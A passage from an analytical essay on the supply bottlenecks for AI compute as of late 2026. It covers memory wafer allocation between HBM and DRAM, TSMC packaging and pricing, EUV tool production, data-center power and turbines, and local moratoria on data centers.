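Memory makers kept shifting wafers to HBM because it was more profitable than ordinary DRAM. But HBM prices were fixed by contract, and ordinary DRAM prices then rose so steeply that DRAM margins matched or passed HBM's. At the old contract prices, a manufacturer had little reason to start another HBM wafer. A buyer who offers a higher price can therefore get a supplier to make more HBM in its existing factories. Chiam and colleagues expected this to show up in the next round of price talks, for 2027.

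AI buyers can get more supply faster by paying more for memory than for logic, because other customers still use much of the memory output and AI buyers can outbid them for it. TSMC's N3 lines are full at nearly any price, and most of their output already goes to AI. The SemiAnalysis figures imply that HBM makes up about 9% of the DRAM bits demanded in 2026, or roughly a quarter of the DRAM wafers, since HBM takes more wafer area per bit. Phones, PCs and other consumer devices account for more than half of memory demand, according to Dylan Patel.

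The bidding gets more expensive as it goes on, though, because each gigabyte of new HBM removes three or four gigabytes of ordinary DRAM from the market. That raises the DRAM price and with it the break-even price of the next HBM wafer. AI buyers are partly bidding against themselves, since AI servers also use a lot of ordinary DRAM. Nvidia's new rack has 1,536 GB of it per CPU, three times as much as the last one.

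#### How much consumers can give up

Chiam and colleagues estimated how much memory a fall in consumer device shipments would free. A 10% drop would free memory equal to about 3% of total DRAM demand, a 25% drop 7%, and a 50% drop 14%. If the wafers freed in the 25% case were used for HBM, they would supply 20–27% of the year's HBM demand. Chiam and colleagues noted that the freed memory equals nearly 80% of that demand in bits, but a wafer made into HBM holds only a third or a quarter as many bits.

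Their base case was a fall of 10–15%, which they thought the memory makers had already planned for. Dylan Patel, speaking the same month, was much gloomier, projecting that phone sales would fall from about 1.1 billion to 800 million in 2026 and to 500–600 million in 2027. His analysts saw the Chinese makers Xiaomi and Oppo halving their cheap and mid-range volumes. Memory use would fall less than sales, because cheap phones contain less memory and buyers of expensive phones keep buying. The price of the 12 GB of memory in an iPhone rose from about $50 to $150, which is tolerable in a $1,000 phone.

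#### Doing without HBM

Ordinary DRAM provides three or four times as much storage per wafer as HBM, but far less bandwidth. A processor connects to its memory along its edges, which are short. One HBM4 stack takes up about 13 millimeters of edge and moves 2,048 bits at a time, 10 billion times a second, or about 2.5 terabytes a second. Ordinary DRAM along the same edge moves 64–128 gigabytes a second, 20 to 40 times less, so the processor would spend most of its time waiting for data. An AI company could sell the slower service at a discount, but Dylan Patel doubted that many customers would want it, since the most valuable tasks tend to be urgent.

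The amount of HBM per chip is also rising. Rubin has 50% more than the original Blackwell, and its successor, Rubin Ultra, will have about four times as much as Rubin. Unless memory output grows at least as fast as HBM per chip, the same number of processors will need a larger share of that output.

New memory fabs will add supply only from late 2027 or 2028. Memory makers lost money in 2023 and built almost no fabs for several years, and after prices recovered they took another three to six months to start building. Micron saved time by buying an existing fab from a Taiwanese maker of older chips. StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript of ASML's earnings call, reports that memory companies were expanding both HBM and ordinary DRAM by July 2026. If both grow, AI buyers will depend less on wafers that would otherwise go to memory for phones.

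### Packaging

TSMC's packaging process, CoWoS, was the main bottleneck in AI chip production a few years ago. Packaging is simpler than making wafers and has shorter lead times, and TSMC expanded its capacity. By March 2026, Chiam and colleagues described CoWoS capacity as tight but easing. TSMC was planning that capacity around the number of N3 wafers it expected, because any extra packaging lines would sit idle.

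Reports from later in the year seem to contradict this. In *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, Chen (2026) found that packaging was in short supply at the end of the third quarter, as were 3nm and 2nm wafers. In *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity*, published on December 4, EconoTimes (2026) listed packaging among the constraints on Broadcom, which designs TPUs with Google, and expected pressure on wafer and packaging supply through 2027 and 2028.

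The two accounts are probably compatible. If TSMC sizes packaging to match its wafer output, both will reach capacity at the same time, and getting more wafers out of existing fabs will make packaging tight. In that case, adding packaging alone may not deliver many more chips, even during a packaging shortage, and TSMC has to expand the two together.

Packaging capacity is cheaper to expand than wafer capacity, and customers can get packaging from companies other than TSMC. TSMC assigned 10–20% of its 2026 capital budget, or $6–13 billion, to packaging, testing, mask making and other items combined, against 70–80% for advanced wafer processes. ASE and its subsidiary SPIL have taken on CoWoS orders, as has Amkor, which Nvidia used for H200 chips bound for China. Intel offers its own method, EMIB, which Amazon and Google have adopted to different degrees for Trainium and TPU chips. A lab or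 chip designer with money can use these alternatives within a year or two, but has no equivalent substitute for N3 wafers.

Smaller parts may be harder to get. Broadcom also named optical components and printed circuit boards as limits, and a shortage of either can delay a finished system when the silicon is ready, even if the missing part is cheap. These parts, like the substrates from Kinsus, come from factories simpler than a fab, so investment should increase their supply faster. But each supplier first has to recognize the shortage and decide to invest.

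### Lithography tools

In the longer run, wafer output depends on the number of lithography machines. Dylan Patel's calculation in the first section came to about three and a half EUV tools for each gigawatt of chips made per year. An N3 wafer goes through roughly 70 lithography steps, 20 of which use EUV, and N3 wafers account for more than half of the EUV exposures in that calculation. The other wafers, nearly all for memory, are three times as numerous but need only about five EUV exposures each.

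Supplying a gigawatt of AI chips a year takes about three and a half EUV tools. The world already has 250–300 of these tools, which could supply 70–85 GW a year if they made nothing for phones, PCs or anything else. Dylan Patel expected ASML to build about 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and a little over 100 in 2030, bringing the total to around 700 by then. On the same condition, those could supply 200 GW a year. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has talked of adding a gigawatt a week by 2030, which would take about a quarter of that capacity.

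ASML has since made plans to expand faster. In July, ASML (2026) put its capacity at about 65 standard ("low-NA") EUV tools for 2026. The company plans to increase that by 30% in 2027 and is considering another 30% for 2028. Capacity would then reach roughly 110 tools in 2028, two years earlier than on Dylan Patel's path. The table compares the two paths, starting from 275 installed tools. It fills in Patel's path evenly for 2028 and 2029, and assumes that ASML's capacity keeps growing by 30% a year in 2029 and 2030, which the company has not promised.

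| Year | Built, Patel's path | Installed | Built, ASML +30% a year | Installed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 70 | 345 | 65 | 340 |
| 2027 | 80 | 425 | 85 | 425 |
| 2028 | 87 | 512 | 110 | 534 |
| 2029 | 93 | 605 | 143 | 677 |
| 2030 | 100 | 705 | 186 | 863 |

The number of tools grows by about a quarter each year on the faster path, while its growth falls to 17% on the slower one. Both paths have the same number of tools at the end of 2027, and the faster one has only 4% more a year later. By 2030 it has 22% more, a difference of about 45 GW of chips a year. A decision to expand in 2026 therefore matters little to someone buying compute in 2028, but quite a lot to someone buying in 2030.

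The table leaves out improvements to the tools. ASML is raising the power of its light source, which lets each machine expose more wafers an hour. It also sells upgrades for machines already in use, one of the few ways to add lithography capacity quickly. Memory makers hope to stack storage cells vertically at the end of the decade, which would produce more bits per EUV exposure.

#### When tools become the limit

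In March Dylan Patel expected cleanroom space to limit supply in 2026 and 2027, and EUV tools to limit it from 2028 or 2029. In July TSMC said that it plans with its tool suppliers well in advance and foresaw no bottlenecks to its expansion. Three months later ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that planned supply would not fully meet demand in 2027 or 2028. Some customers already wanted to order for 2029 and 2030, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026), and ASML was looking for ways to expand further.

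By early December TSMC had changed its account. Shilov (2026), in *'Remember his face'*, reported that Wei, speaking in front of the chief executives of ASML, Lam Research and Applied Materials, blamed the lack of wafers on a shortage of tools. TSMC has an interest in blaming its suppliers, but ASML had said much the same about itself. Lam and Applied make machines for depositing and etching material, so the shortage seems to extend beyond lithography. It also seems to have come a year or more earlier than Dylan Patel expected.

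### Why a hundredfold gap does not bring faster expansion

Since so little fab equipment supports so much revenue, it seems odd that nobody pays for more of it. Dwarkesh Patel raised this point in the August interview. He estimated that $6 billion of fab spending, including the building, creates the capacity to make one gigawatt of chips every year, and he supposed that a gigawatt earns $100 billion a year. Over five years the fab makes five gigawatts of chips. The first gigawatt runs for five years, the second for four, and so on, which adds up to 15 gigawatt-years, or $1.5 trillion of revenue. If half of that goes to everyone else in the supply chain, more than $100 is still left for each dollar spent on the fab.

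His revenue figure is high. Anthropic's peak was $50 billion per gigawatt, which gives about $60 per dollar spent on the fab, and OpenAI's 2025 average of $10.5 billion gives $13. A larger problem is that the fab is a small part of the investment. Five gigawatts of data centers cost another $250 billion, so at Anthropic's peak rate the whole project takes in about $3 for each dollar of capital, before operating costs and research. That is still attractive, but it is an ordinary good investment, far short of a hundredfold return. The 100-to-1 ratio measures how much revenue is held up by the lack of a cheap input.

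Such a gap should still attract money, and Dylan Patel agreed that it eventually will, but he gave several reasons for the delay. One is the physical difficulty of building EUV tools. Each tool contains about 18 mirrors made of extremely thin, nearly perfect layers. The German firm Zeiss makes the mirrors, and Patel guessed that fewer than a thousand specialists there do this work. ASML assembles each machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, ships it, and reassembles it at the customer's site, which takes months. Patel has also heard ASML mention more than 10,000 suppliers, and a shortage at any important one could hold up the rest.

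Another reason is that suppliers forecast cautiously, though this had begun to change at Zeiss. By his account, the company did not expect in March to need mirrors for 100 tools a year, but by August it did. He thought the economics already justified more.

ASML does not earn the $100 either. It has raised its prices only in line with the performance of its machines, so most of the gain from a successful expansion would go to other companies, while ASML would bear the loss on its new factories if demand collapsed. Dylan Patel imagined a speculator who paid ASML $1 billion for the right to buy ten tools two years later and then sold that right at a profit. He doubted that ASML would agree to this, but the resale price would reveal a shortage that low prices hide from the people who could end it.

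Dwarkesh Patel asked why a lab with hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue wouldn't pay for the expansion itself. Dylan Patel conceded that giving Zeiss $10 billion would change things if someone did the same for every other company in the supply chain. But he expected nobody to do it in 2026 or the following two years, because the labs' revenue would still be far below the roughly $2 trillion of capital spending he forecast for 2027, and they had more urgent uses for their money. He kept his estimate of about 100 tools for 2030.

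A lab also has a reason not to pay Zeiss that neither of them raised, which is that its rivals would share the benefit. The new tools would go to TSMC and the memory makers, and the chips would go to whoever had ordered them. A lab that takes a quarter of new chips would pay the whole bill for a quarter of the benefit. With a gap this wide, that could still be worth it, but its rivals would get the rest for free, so the lab would gain compute without extending its lead. A lab that cares mainly about its lead would rather spend the $10 billion renting chips its rivals might otherwise get.

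The disagreement is about how much of the limit is physical. If the limit is mostly mirror production, supply in 2030 will be close to 100 tools a year whatever the labs earn, but if it is mostly caution about expanding, large prepayments could raise supply. The 2026 record gives the second view some support. Within months, ASML raised its plan for 2027 from 80 tools to about 85, then began studying 110 for 2028. According to StatementDog, the increases through 2028 that ASML announced in July did not require new cleanroom space. ASML also began building a second major campus in September. None of this helps much before 2028, but a five-year forecast that treats tool output as fixed is probably too pessimistic.

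### Where threefold growth comes from, and what runs out

AI compute has been growing roughly threefold a year. A rough breakdown of that growth is

1.4 × 1.2 × 1.8 ≈ 3.0

The 1.4 is Moore's law, the yearly improvement in how much computing a given area of silicon can do. The 1.2 is growth in the number of leading-edge wafers, which comes from new fabs. The 1.8 is growth in the share of those wafers used for AI instead of phones, PCs and other products.

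The last factor, growth in AI's share of N3, contributes more than half of the total growth on a logarithmic scale, but that share cannot exceed 100%. If it rises from just under 60% in 2026 to 86% in 2027, it grows by a factor of about 1.46. After that, it can grow by a factor of at most 1.16. With the other two factors unchanged, total growth would fall from threefold to about 2.5-fold in 2027, just under twofold in 2028, and 1.7-fold a year after that.

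Dylan Patel's forecasts in gigawatts fit this breakdown quite well. He expects the world to add 30 GW in 2026, 50 GW in 2027 and about 70 GW in 2028, which is growth by factors of 1.67 and then 1.4. Without Moore's law, which affects computing per wafer more than the number of wafers, the breakdown predicts 1.2 × 1.46 = 1.75 and then 1.2 × 1.16 = 1.4. The wafer shares and the gigawatts both come from SemiAnalysis, so the agreement shows that the forecasts are consistent with each other but is not independent evidence.

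Three things could keep growth higher for longer. First, AI chips will move to TSMC's next process, N2, which accounted for 3% of its wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 30% for N3. Phones are the first large users of N2, so AI chips can displace phone chips a second time. Second, ASML's faster plan would raise the 1.2 to about 1.25 if the fabs are ready for the tools. Third, chip designers can get more useful work from the same silicon by improving the connections between chips or using less precise arithmetic, as they did with Blackwell. Moving N2 wafers from phones to AI could add the most, but it is also limited.

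Until about 2027, a lab can grow partly by outbidding phone buyers for wafers, which has been easy. The third factor ends once AI has nearly all the leading-edge wafers. After that, a lab that wants to grow faster than the total supply of AI compute has to take compute from other users of AI chips, including its rivals.

### Lead times grow with the size of the investment

Epoch AI has tried to put the different delays on one scale by estimating how lead time changes as a lab invests more in compute. It defined lead time as the time from planning a new AI model to deploying it.

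| Main constraint | Lab's compute investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Substantially upgrading a fab | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

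Epoch AI used these to derive a rule of thumb that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times. The delays add up because Epoch AI assumes that investors wait to see what one round of spending earns before they commit to a bigger one. At the time of the estimate, OpenAI had a little over $15 billion worth of compute, and the total was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would reach $1 trillion around 2030, or about 2035 if lead times lengthen.

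The rule is approximate. Epoch AI thought the true effect might be half as large or less, and in one place it gave its central estimate as eight months instead of a year. Data centers typically take one to two years to build, but xAI built Colossus in 122 days. The table also mixes two kinds of delay. A new fab takes four to five years from the first decision, including permits, but TSMC can add one to an existing site much faster. The Tainan fab it announced in October 2026 should be producing by mid-2028.

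The assumption that investors would be cautious has proved least accurate. OpenAI grew from about 0.6 GW to 2 GW during 2025 and was on course for more than 5 GW by the end of 2026, which is well above 2.2-fold growth a year. Anthropic's lenders supplied tens of billions of dollars for its TPUs on the basis of much smaller revenue. Companies have ordered chips, buildings and turbines at the same time, so the delays overlap instead of adding up. The slowdown Epoch AI predicted had not happened by late 2026, although the wafer shares suggest that one is coming for a different reason.

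The table is more useful for separating what one lab can do from what all labs can do together. A single lab with an extra $10 billion can use the options in the upper rows to get chips ahead of another buyer and have more compute within months. When every lab has extra billions, few chips are left to take from other buyers, and more compute has to come from the options in the bottom rows. The money labs spend in 2026 may then pay for chips made in 2028, on tools that ASML has yet to build.

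## Power and data-center sites

A finished chip earns no revenue until it is installed in a data center with power and cooling. Labs and the companies that lease them space also compete for data centers, but extra money is more effective at securing data centers than wafers, at least in places that still allow construction.

### What a site needs

Most large data centers draw their power from the grid. The developer asks the local utility for a connection, and the utility works out whether its lines and power plants can carry the extra load when the grid is under the most strain. If they can't, someone has to build more lines or plants first. The site also needs a substation, with transformers to lower the voltage and switchgear to control the current. It needs land-use permits, and an air permit if it burns gas. Epoch AI noted that an empty parcel is therefore a poor substitute for a site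 whose owner has already completed this work.

A data center needs more power than its chips consume. Dylan Patel adds 20–30% for cooling and for losses in transmission and conversion. A site that makes its own electricity also needs spare generators to cover maintenance, so one gigawatt of computing may take about 1.5 GW of generating capacity.

Money speeds up construction the most. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and xAI's 140 MW project took 122 days. Manufacturers also make more electrical equipment when demand rises. GE Vernova (2026), which makes turbines and grid equipment, shipped about 9,000 units of one type of switchgear in 2025 and planned about 10,500 for 2026 from the same factories. It was also filling $800 million of US transformer orders from its plants around the world.

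Skilled labor is harder to expand. A 1.2 GW site that Crusoe is building for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, had about 5,000 workers at its peak. Dwarkesh Patel calculated that building 100 GW at once would take about 400,000 people, in a country with some 800,000 electricians. Dylan Patel agreed that labor is a huge constraint and expected electricians' wages to double or triple again. Developers can reduce the work on site by ordering whole rows of servers with the wiring and plumbing already installed, mostly from factories in Asia.

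Money has the least effect on the utility's study and on permits. A developer can pay for a new substation, but an official still has to approve it.

### What doubling the power price does

Dylan Patel's argument that the US can solve its power problem starts from how little of the cost of compute is electricity. Epoch AI's model of a 1 GW data center gives the inputs for a rough sum. The site pays 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, its computers draw 71% of their rated power on average, and cooling and other overheads multiply the total by 1.14:

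1,000,000 kW × 8,760 hours × 0.71 × 1.14 × $0.0834 ≈ $590 million a year

That is 7% of the $8.5 billion that the site costs each year.

| Price of electricity | Electricity per year | Total cost per year | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3 cents per kWh | $0.6 billion | $8.5 billion | |
| Doubled | $1.2 billion | $9.1 billion | 7% |
| Quadrupled | $2.4 billion | $10.3 billion | 21% |

In Patel's own example, doubling the price of power also raises the cost of running an H100 by 7%, from $1.40 to $1.50 an hour. Bernstein's estimate of electricity costs, in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, is higher, at $1.3 billion a year, because it assumes 15 cents per kilowatt-hour and a site that draws a full gigawatt all year. Even with that estimate, doubling the price of electricity would add only about 15% to the yearly cost in Epoch AI's model.

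Delay costs far more than electricity. A gigawatt of chips rents for $10–15 billion a year, so its owner loses $0.8–1.25 billion for each month it stands finished but idle, more than a year of electricity costs at Epoch AI's price. A developer who can open a few months earlier by paying double for power should nearly always do so.

This is why expensive generators can make sense. The cheapest large gas plants are combined-cycle plants, which use the turbine's waste heat to make more electricity. Dwarkesh Patel put their cost at about $1,500 per kilowatt, and Dylan Patel thought data centers could afford generators costing up to $3,500 per kilowatt. For 1.5 GW of generators, the difference is $3 billion, or 6% of the cost of a $50 billion data center.

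Only three companies make the large turbines for combined-cycle plants, but Patel's firm tracks 16 makers of gas-powered generating equipment of all kinds. Their products include converted aircraft engines (aeroderivatives), truck-type piston engines and fuel cells. The neocloud Nebius is running ship engines for a Microsoft data center in New Jersey. Data centers can also use solar panels and wind turbines with batteries. Patel expected several of these technologies to supply tens of gigawatts each, and about half of new data-center capacity to be "behind the meter" (powered by its own generators instead of the grid) by the end of the decade.

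The grid also has spare capacity, because utilities size it for a few hours of extreme demand. Coal and combined-cycle gas plants in the US ran at only 50–55% of capacity over the past decade, according to S&P Global. Ostrovsky (2026) reported in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that the grid could serve another 76 GW if data centers cut their yearly consumption by 0.25%, all of it at peak times. That is equivalent to switching off for 22 hours a year, which would cost a gigawatt site roughly $25–40 million in rent. Long and Lee (2025) put the spare capacity at 76–126 GW in *Bridging the Gap*. The lost rent is trivial, so something else must be keeping data centers from using this capacity. Ostrovsky pointed to unsolved technical problems, and Patel admitted that the regulation would not be easy.

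### Turbine orders and connection queues

Strong demand for gas turbines has left manufacturers with large backlogs. In July 2026 GE Vernova had contracts for 116 GW of turbines, nearly six years of output at its current rate of 20 GW a year. It expected to end the year mostly sold out through 2030 and more than half sold out for 2031. Jaffe (2026) reported backlogs of 69 GW at Siemens Energy and 35 GW at Mitsubishi, counting only Mitsubishi's largest turbines.

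About 80% of GE Vernova's customers by volume are traditional ones such as utilities, and 20% are data centers. If that share held across the three big turbine makers, whose combined output Dwarkesh Patel recalled as about 60 GW a year, data centers would get 12 GW of turbines a year directly. That would run about 8 GW of computing, compared with the 20 GW that Dylan Patel expected the US to add in 2026. The true figure is higher because utilities will use some of their own turbines to serve data centers. Still, the large turbines can't power the expansion alone, and Dylan Patel's argument depends on the grid and less efficient machines supplying the rest.

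Buyers are turning to aeroderivative turbines. In the second quarter, GE Vernova took orders for 61 of them and 52 heavy-duty turbines. Its chief executive, Scott Strazik, had predicted in October 2025 that the rush for power would favor aeroderivatives in the short term, but that heavy-duty turbines would win out in the 2030s because of their better economics, Utility Dive reported.

Turbine supply rises when buyers pay more, but slowly. In October 2025 Strazik saw no reason yet to go beyond 20 GW a year. By July 2026 GE Vernova planned to produce 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030, using its existing factories and customers' down payments. ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026) reported in November that the company expected its average price per kilowatt in 2026 to be nearly 50% above 2025. Some of that increase reflects the shift to aeroderivatives, which cost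 more per kilowatt. A 50% rise in planned output for a price rise of 50% or less suggests a supply elasticity of at least 1 over four years, though it is close to zero for someone who needs a new turbine in 2027.

A late buyer can still get a turbine by paying someone who ordered early. GE Vernova told investors at a 2026 conference that customers often put down 20–25% of a turbine's price to reserve a production slot, sometimes before they have hired a builder or secured fuel. Dylan Patel said some people who foresaw the shortage bought up turbines between 2023 and 2025 and now charge a premium for them. ASML's lithography tools have no comparable resale market.

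Grid connections are the tighter limit. Ostrovsky described them as the bottleneck that pushed AI companies toward on-site gas. In New York alone, data centers had requested nearly 12 GW by May 2026, more than 8 GW of it in 2025, according to the law firm Linklaters. Such queues overstate real demand because developers can apply for sites they may never build. But in April the head of a cloud company said customers had already claimed all the power available through 2026, according to Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch*. Dylan Patel said data centers were running late at companies including Microsoft, Amazon, Google and several neoclouds.

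*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, assumes that electricity is the tightest limit on American computing. That is easier to defend for grid power than for electricity in general. The dispute with Patel is mostly about how many developers can get power without the grid, and how soon.

### Many owners, and places closed to every bidder

A lab that wants more N3 wafers depends on TSMC, whose lines are full, but powered sites belong to hundreds of utilities, landowners, former bitcoin miners and cloud companies, each with a few hundred megawatts. A richer buyer can sign with several of them at once, as Anthropic and Fluidstack did, so that the sites advance in parallel. No single owner can hold up the whole plan, and one lab's purchases raise the price in other regions only slightly. Because the lab's share of spending in any one market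 is small, its spending elasticity in the earlier model is close to 1.

Splitting compute between sites is a disadvantage because data moves more slowly between sites than within one, though this matters little for serving customers. Training the largest models may need 10 GW by the end of the decade, more than the roughly 7 GW that the largest US power plant can generate, so labs will probably have to connect distant sites for training anyway.

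The exception is a place that refuses data centers. On November 3, 2026, Americans voted on 41 local measures to restrict them, in 10 states according to CNBC, as cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Voters in only one town sided with the data centers. Ruddock (2026) counted 13 states in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*. Ten cities and villages in Ohio amended their charters to restrict the largest data centers, several with more than 70% of the vote.

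The industry tried to solve this problem through political spending. A network of political groups with major donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put millions of dollars into the elections, but Ruddock thinks it achieved little.

Part of the opposition arises because data centers can absorb a doubling of the power price, as calculated above, but their neighbors on the same grid can't. Ostrovsky cited an independent market monitor's finding that data centers caused up to a quarter of a 76% rise in wholesale prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest in early 2026. Others blame flawed forecasts by the grid operator, and between 2020 and 2025 prices often rose less in states with many data centers. Generating power from gas on site avoids some of the strain on the grid but raises objections about air pollution. Nitrogen dioxide levels spiked near xAI's site in Memphis after the company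 installed turbines.

New York has gone furthest at the state level. On July 14, Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order pausing state environmental permits for data centers that can use 50 MW or more. Her office said the pause would last up to a year, but Jones Day's *New York Enacts First Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026) pointed out that the order sets no such limit. In April, Maine Governor Janet Mills vetoed a moratorium on sites above 20 MW. According to the Rockefeller Institute, she would have signed it with an exemption for one project. Her elected successor, Hannah Pingree, has also called for a pause.

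Local restrictions were still small relative to data-center construction when the year's elections began. McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* estimated in August that more than 100 local bans and restrictions had blocked or delayed $64 billion of projects. That is about 1.3 GW of capacity if the figure includes chips, or five or six GW if it covers only buildings. A developer turned away by one town can usually look for a site in the next county.

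Dylan Patel suggested avoiding permitting trouble by building in Texas, where developers can skip much of the red tape. But the state's governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, called during her campaign for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions, and Georgia's governor-elect, Keisha Lance Bottoms, also wants a pause. If either state stopped issuing permits, developers would immediately lose a large share of their alternative sites.

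Some Texas politicians want to end the sales-tax exemption for data centers. At the state's 6.25% rate, that would add about $1.9 billion to the $30 billion of hardware in a gigawatt site, as much as three years of electricity would cost, but a rich lab could pay it. By contrast, a moratorium allows no new sites, however much a lab can pay. It also makes existing sites more valuable, which favors whichever lab signed for them first.

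### Whether chips or power are short at the end of 2026

High rents for working chips could reflect a shortage of either chips or power, because a tenant pays for both together. If power were the scarcer input, owners would want to replace their H100s with newer chips, which do several times as much work per watt. Instead, labs signed contracts to rent H100s for two or three more years at up to $2.40 an hour, which suggests new chips were harder to get than power. Some owners may also have kept their H100s because many older buildings can't easily cool the newest racks.

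As of December 2026, chip supply probably still limits how much compute the US as a whole can add. TSMC and Broadcom both reported a shortage of wafers that month. Power and sites determine where the chips go and how late some of them start running. In New York, permits are the limit on new large sites, however many chips a developer can buy.

In China, unlike in New York, the limit is almost certainly chips rather than power. China connected 429 GW of generating capacity in 2024, about ten times as much as the US, according to an article in the Delaware Valley Journal. Most of that was wind and solar, which produce well below their rated capacity, but the addition is still very large. Yet Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Chips are probably also the limit in Australia, Malaysia,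 Indonesia and India, where Dylan Patel saw data centers going up much faster than before. More than 70% of AI data centers are still in the US.

Even during a national shortage, some chips can arrive before their building is ready. Their owner can send them to another site, rent or sell them to someone with spare power, or store them. Storing them for six months uses up a tenth of a five-year working life, and Dylan Patel argued that the first six months are the most valuable. Some cloud providers take six months to get chips running even in a finished building, partly because about 15% of new Blackwell chips have to be removed for repair or reseating. Delays in finishing buildings may have contributed to the recent fall in rents for some advanced Nvidia chips.

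Keeping a powered site empty until chips arrive is much cheaper than keeping chips idle until a site has power. At the annual rates Epoch AI uses to spread out capital costs (24% for servers and 13% for buildings), $30 billion of idle hardware costs about $7 billion a year, while the $14 billion site that houses it costs less than $2 billion. A lab with money to spare should therefore secure more sites than it expects to fill. The spare sites add no compute while chips are short, but they let the lab take any chips a rival has bought and cannot yet plug in.

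## How foundries, memory makers and Nvidia decide who gets supply

If chips are scarcer than power, a lab's compute depends on how chip suppliers choose between customers. TSMC, the memory makers and Nvidia all have more orders than they can fill, and none of them simply sells to the highest bidder. A lab's extra revenue may buy a lot from a supplier that favors early orders, if it arrives early enough, but it buys much less from one that bases allocations on last year's volumes.

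### Why charge less than customers would pay

An N3 wafer costs roughly $20,000, so the 55,000 wafers in a gigawatt of Rubin chips cost about $1.1 billion. That is about 2% of the cost of a $50 billion data center. If TSMC doubled its wafer price, the data center would cost about 2% more, and few AI customers would cancel their orders. The price at which demand matches supply is therefore probably far above what TSMC charges.

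TSMC would risk losing customers by charging that price. Suppose a customer buys $20 billion of wafers a year, and TSMC adds a 50% surcharge during a two-year shortage. The surcharge brings in $20 billion. If TSMC would otherwise earn $10 billion a year from this customer over the following decade, the surcharge loses money if it lowers the chance of keeping the customer by more than 20 percentage points. TSMC faces this risk despite its lead. Dylan Patel reported that Apple was already talking to other manufacturers because TSMC had less capacity for it.

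TSMC also has to consider who will still be buying when the shortage ends, because a new fab needs orders for many years after it opens. The highest bidder in 2026 might be a startup that no longer exists in 2030, while a maker of ordinary server processors will almost certainly still need wafers. Keeping prices low and choosing customers carefully helps protect TSMC if demand collapses.

Memory makers have less reason than foundries to limit price increases during a shortage. A buyer can switch between Samsung, SK hynix and Micron more easily than it can move a processor design to another foundry, so restraint on price probably earns memory makers less loyalty. In March, Patel expected them to double or triple their prices again, and noted that TSMC was not raising its own.

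### How a customer gets wafers from TSMC

*TSMC's N2 Node is Almost Booked Out for the Next Two Years*, an early 2026 article in the Taipei newsletter Culpium, describes how TSMC usually allocates wafers. Customers tell TSMC how many wafers they will need each quarter. TSMC plans its capacity and tells each customer how many it will get, and the customer then pays to lock in its production slots. Payment was due about six months before manufacturing started, and manufacturing and packaging took another four to six months, so a chip designer had to decide on its order up to a year before delivery.

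Getting an allocation took longer. TSMC was urging customers to apply for N2 capacity as far ahead as the second quarter of 2027, and Culpium's sources thought the lead time might soon reach six quarters. At that lead time, TSMC would start the first wafers for a customer applying in December 2026 in mid-2028, and the customer would receive chips near the end of that year. TSMC accepts last-minute requests, called hot lots, but charges a large premium and doesn't guarantee them.

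When demand exceeds its capacity, TSMC seems to favor products with steady demand. Amazon has TSMC make both its AI chip, Trainium, and its general-purpose processor, Graviton, on N3. According to Patel, TSMC was much happier to allocate wafers to Graviton because it expects the processor business to grow slowly and last. It likewise preferred AMD's processors to AMD's AI chips. This preference works against frontier labs, whose demand for AI chips has grown quickly and could fall quickly.

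Nvidia mostly sells AI chips, yet it got most of the N3 supply for AI. Patel says this is because Nvidia ordered earlier than Google or Amazon, agreed not to cancel orders or return wafers, and may in some cases have paid deposits. Google and Amazon also had technical problems, which delayed one chip by a couple of quarters, so TSMC saw them delaying while Nvidia kept asking for more.

TSMC also checked whether Nvidia could use the wafers. It asked circuit board makers whether they had enough capacity, and it asked memory companies who had secured their output. The memory companies said Nvidia had. A processor is useless without memory, so a customer's place in TSMC's queue depends partly on its place in other suppliers' queues.

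#### The price increases of 2026

By summer, TSMC was raising prices after all. In June, TechNews 科技新報's *台積電漲價！範圍將涵蓋所有先進製程，漲價原因則是因為這個* (2026) reported increases of 5–10% on every process from 7nm down, not only 3nm. Plans for another 5–10% in 2027 followed in July. Shilov (2026), in *TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services*, added that customers wanting more high-performance capacity than they originally ordered would pay a further premium of 10–15%.

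TSMC declined to discuss its pricing policy but said that it sets prices by long-term customer value and strategy, not short-term market conditions (박, 2026, *TSMC, 내년 반도체 생산가격 최대 10% 올린다*). The article attributed the increase mainly to more expensive materials and tools and to the cost of new factories abroad. Those costs don't explain the extra premium as easily. A wafer costs about the same to make whether the customer asked for it in January or June, so the premium looks like a charge for scarcity.

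However, even the full 25% increase would add less than $0.3 billion to the cost of a gigawatt of chips, or about half a percent of the cost of the data center. Patel's claim that TSMC doesn't raise prices is out of date, but his broader point still holds. An increase this small turns away almost no AI customers, so TSMC still has to decide which of them go without.

### How Google sold its TPUs and then ran short

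Google asked TSMC for more wafers around the end of 2025 but could get only 5–10% more for 2026. In Dylan Patel's reconstruction, Google ran short partly because it had promised so many of its TPUs to Anthropic a few months earlier.

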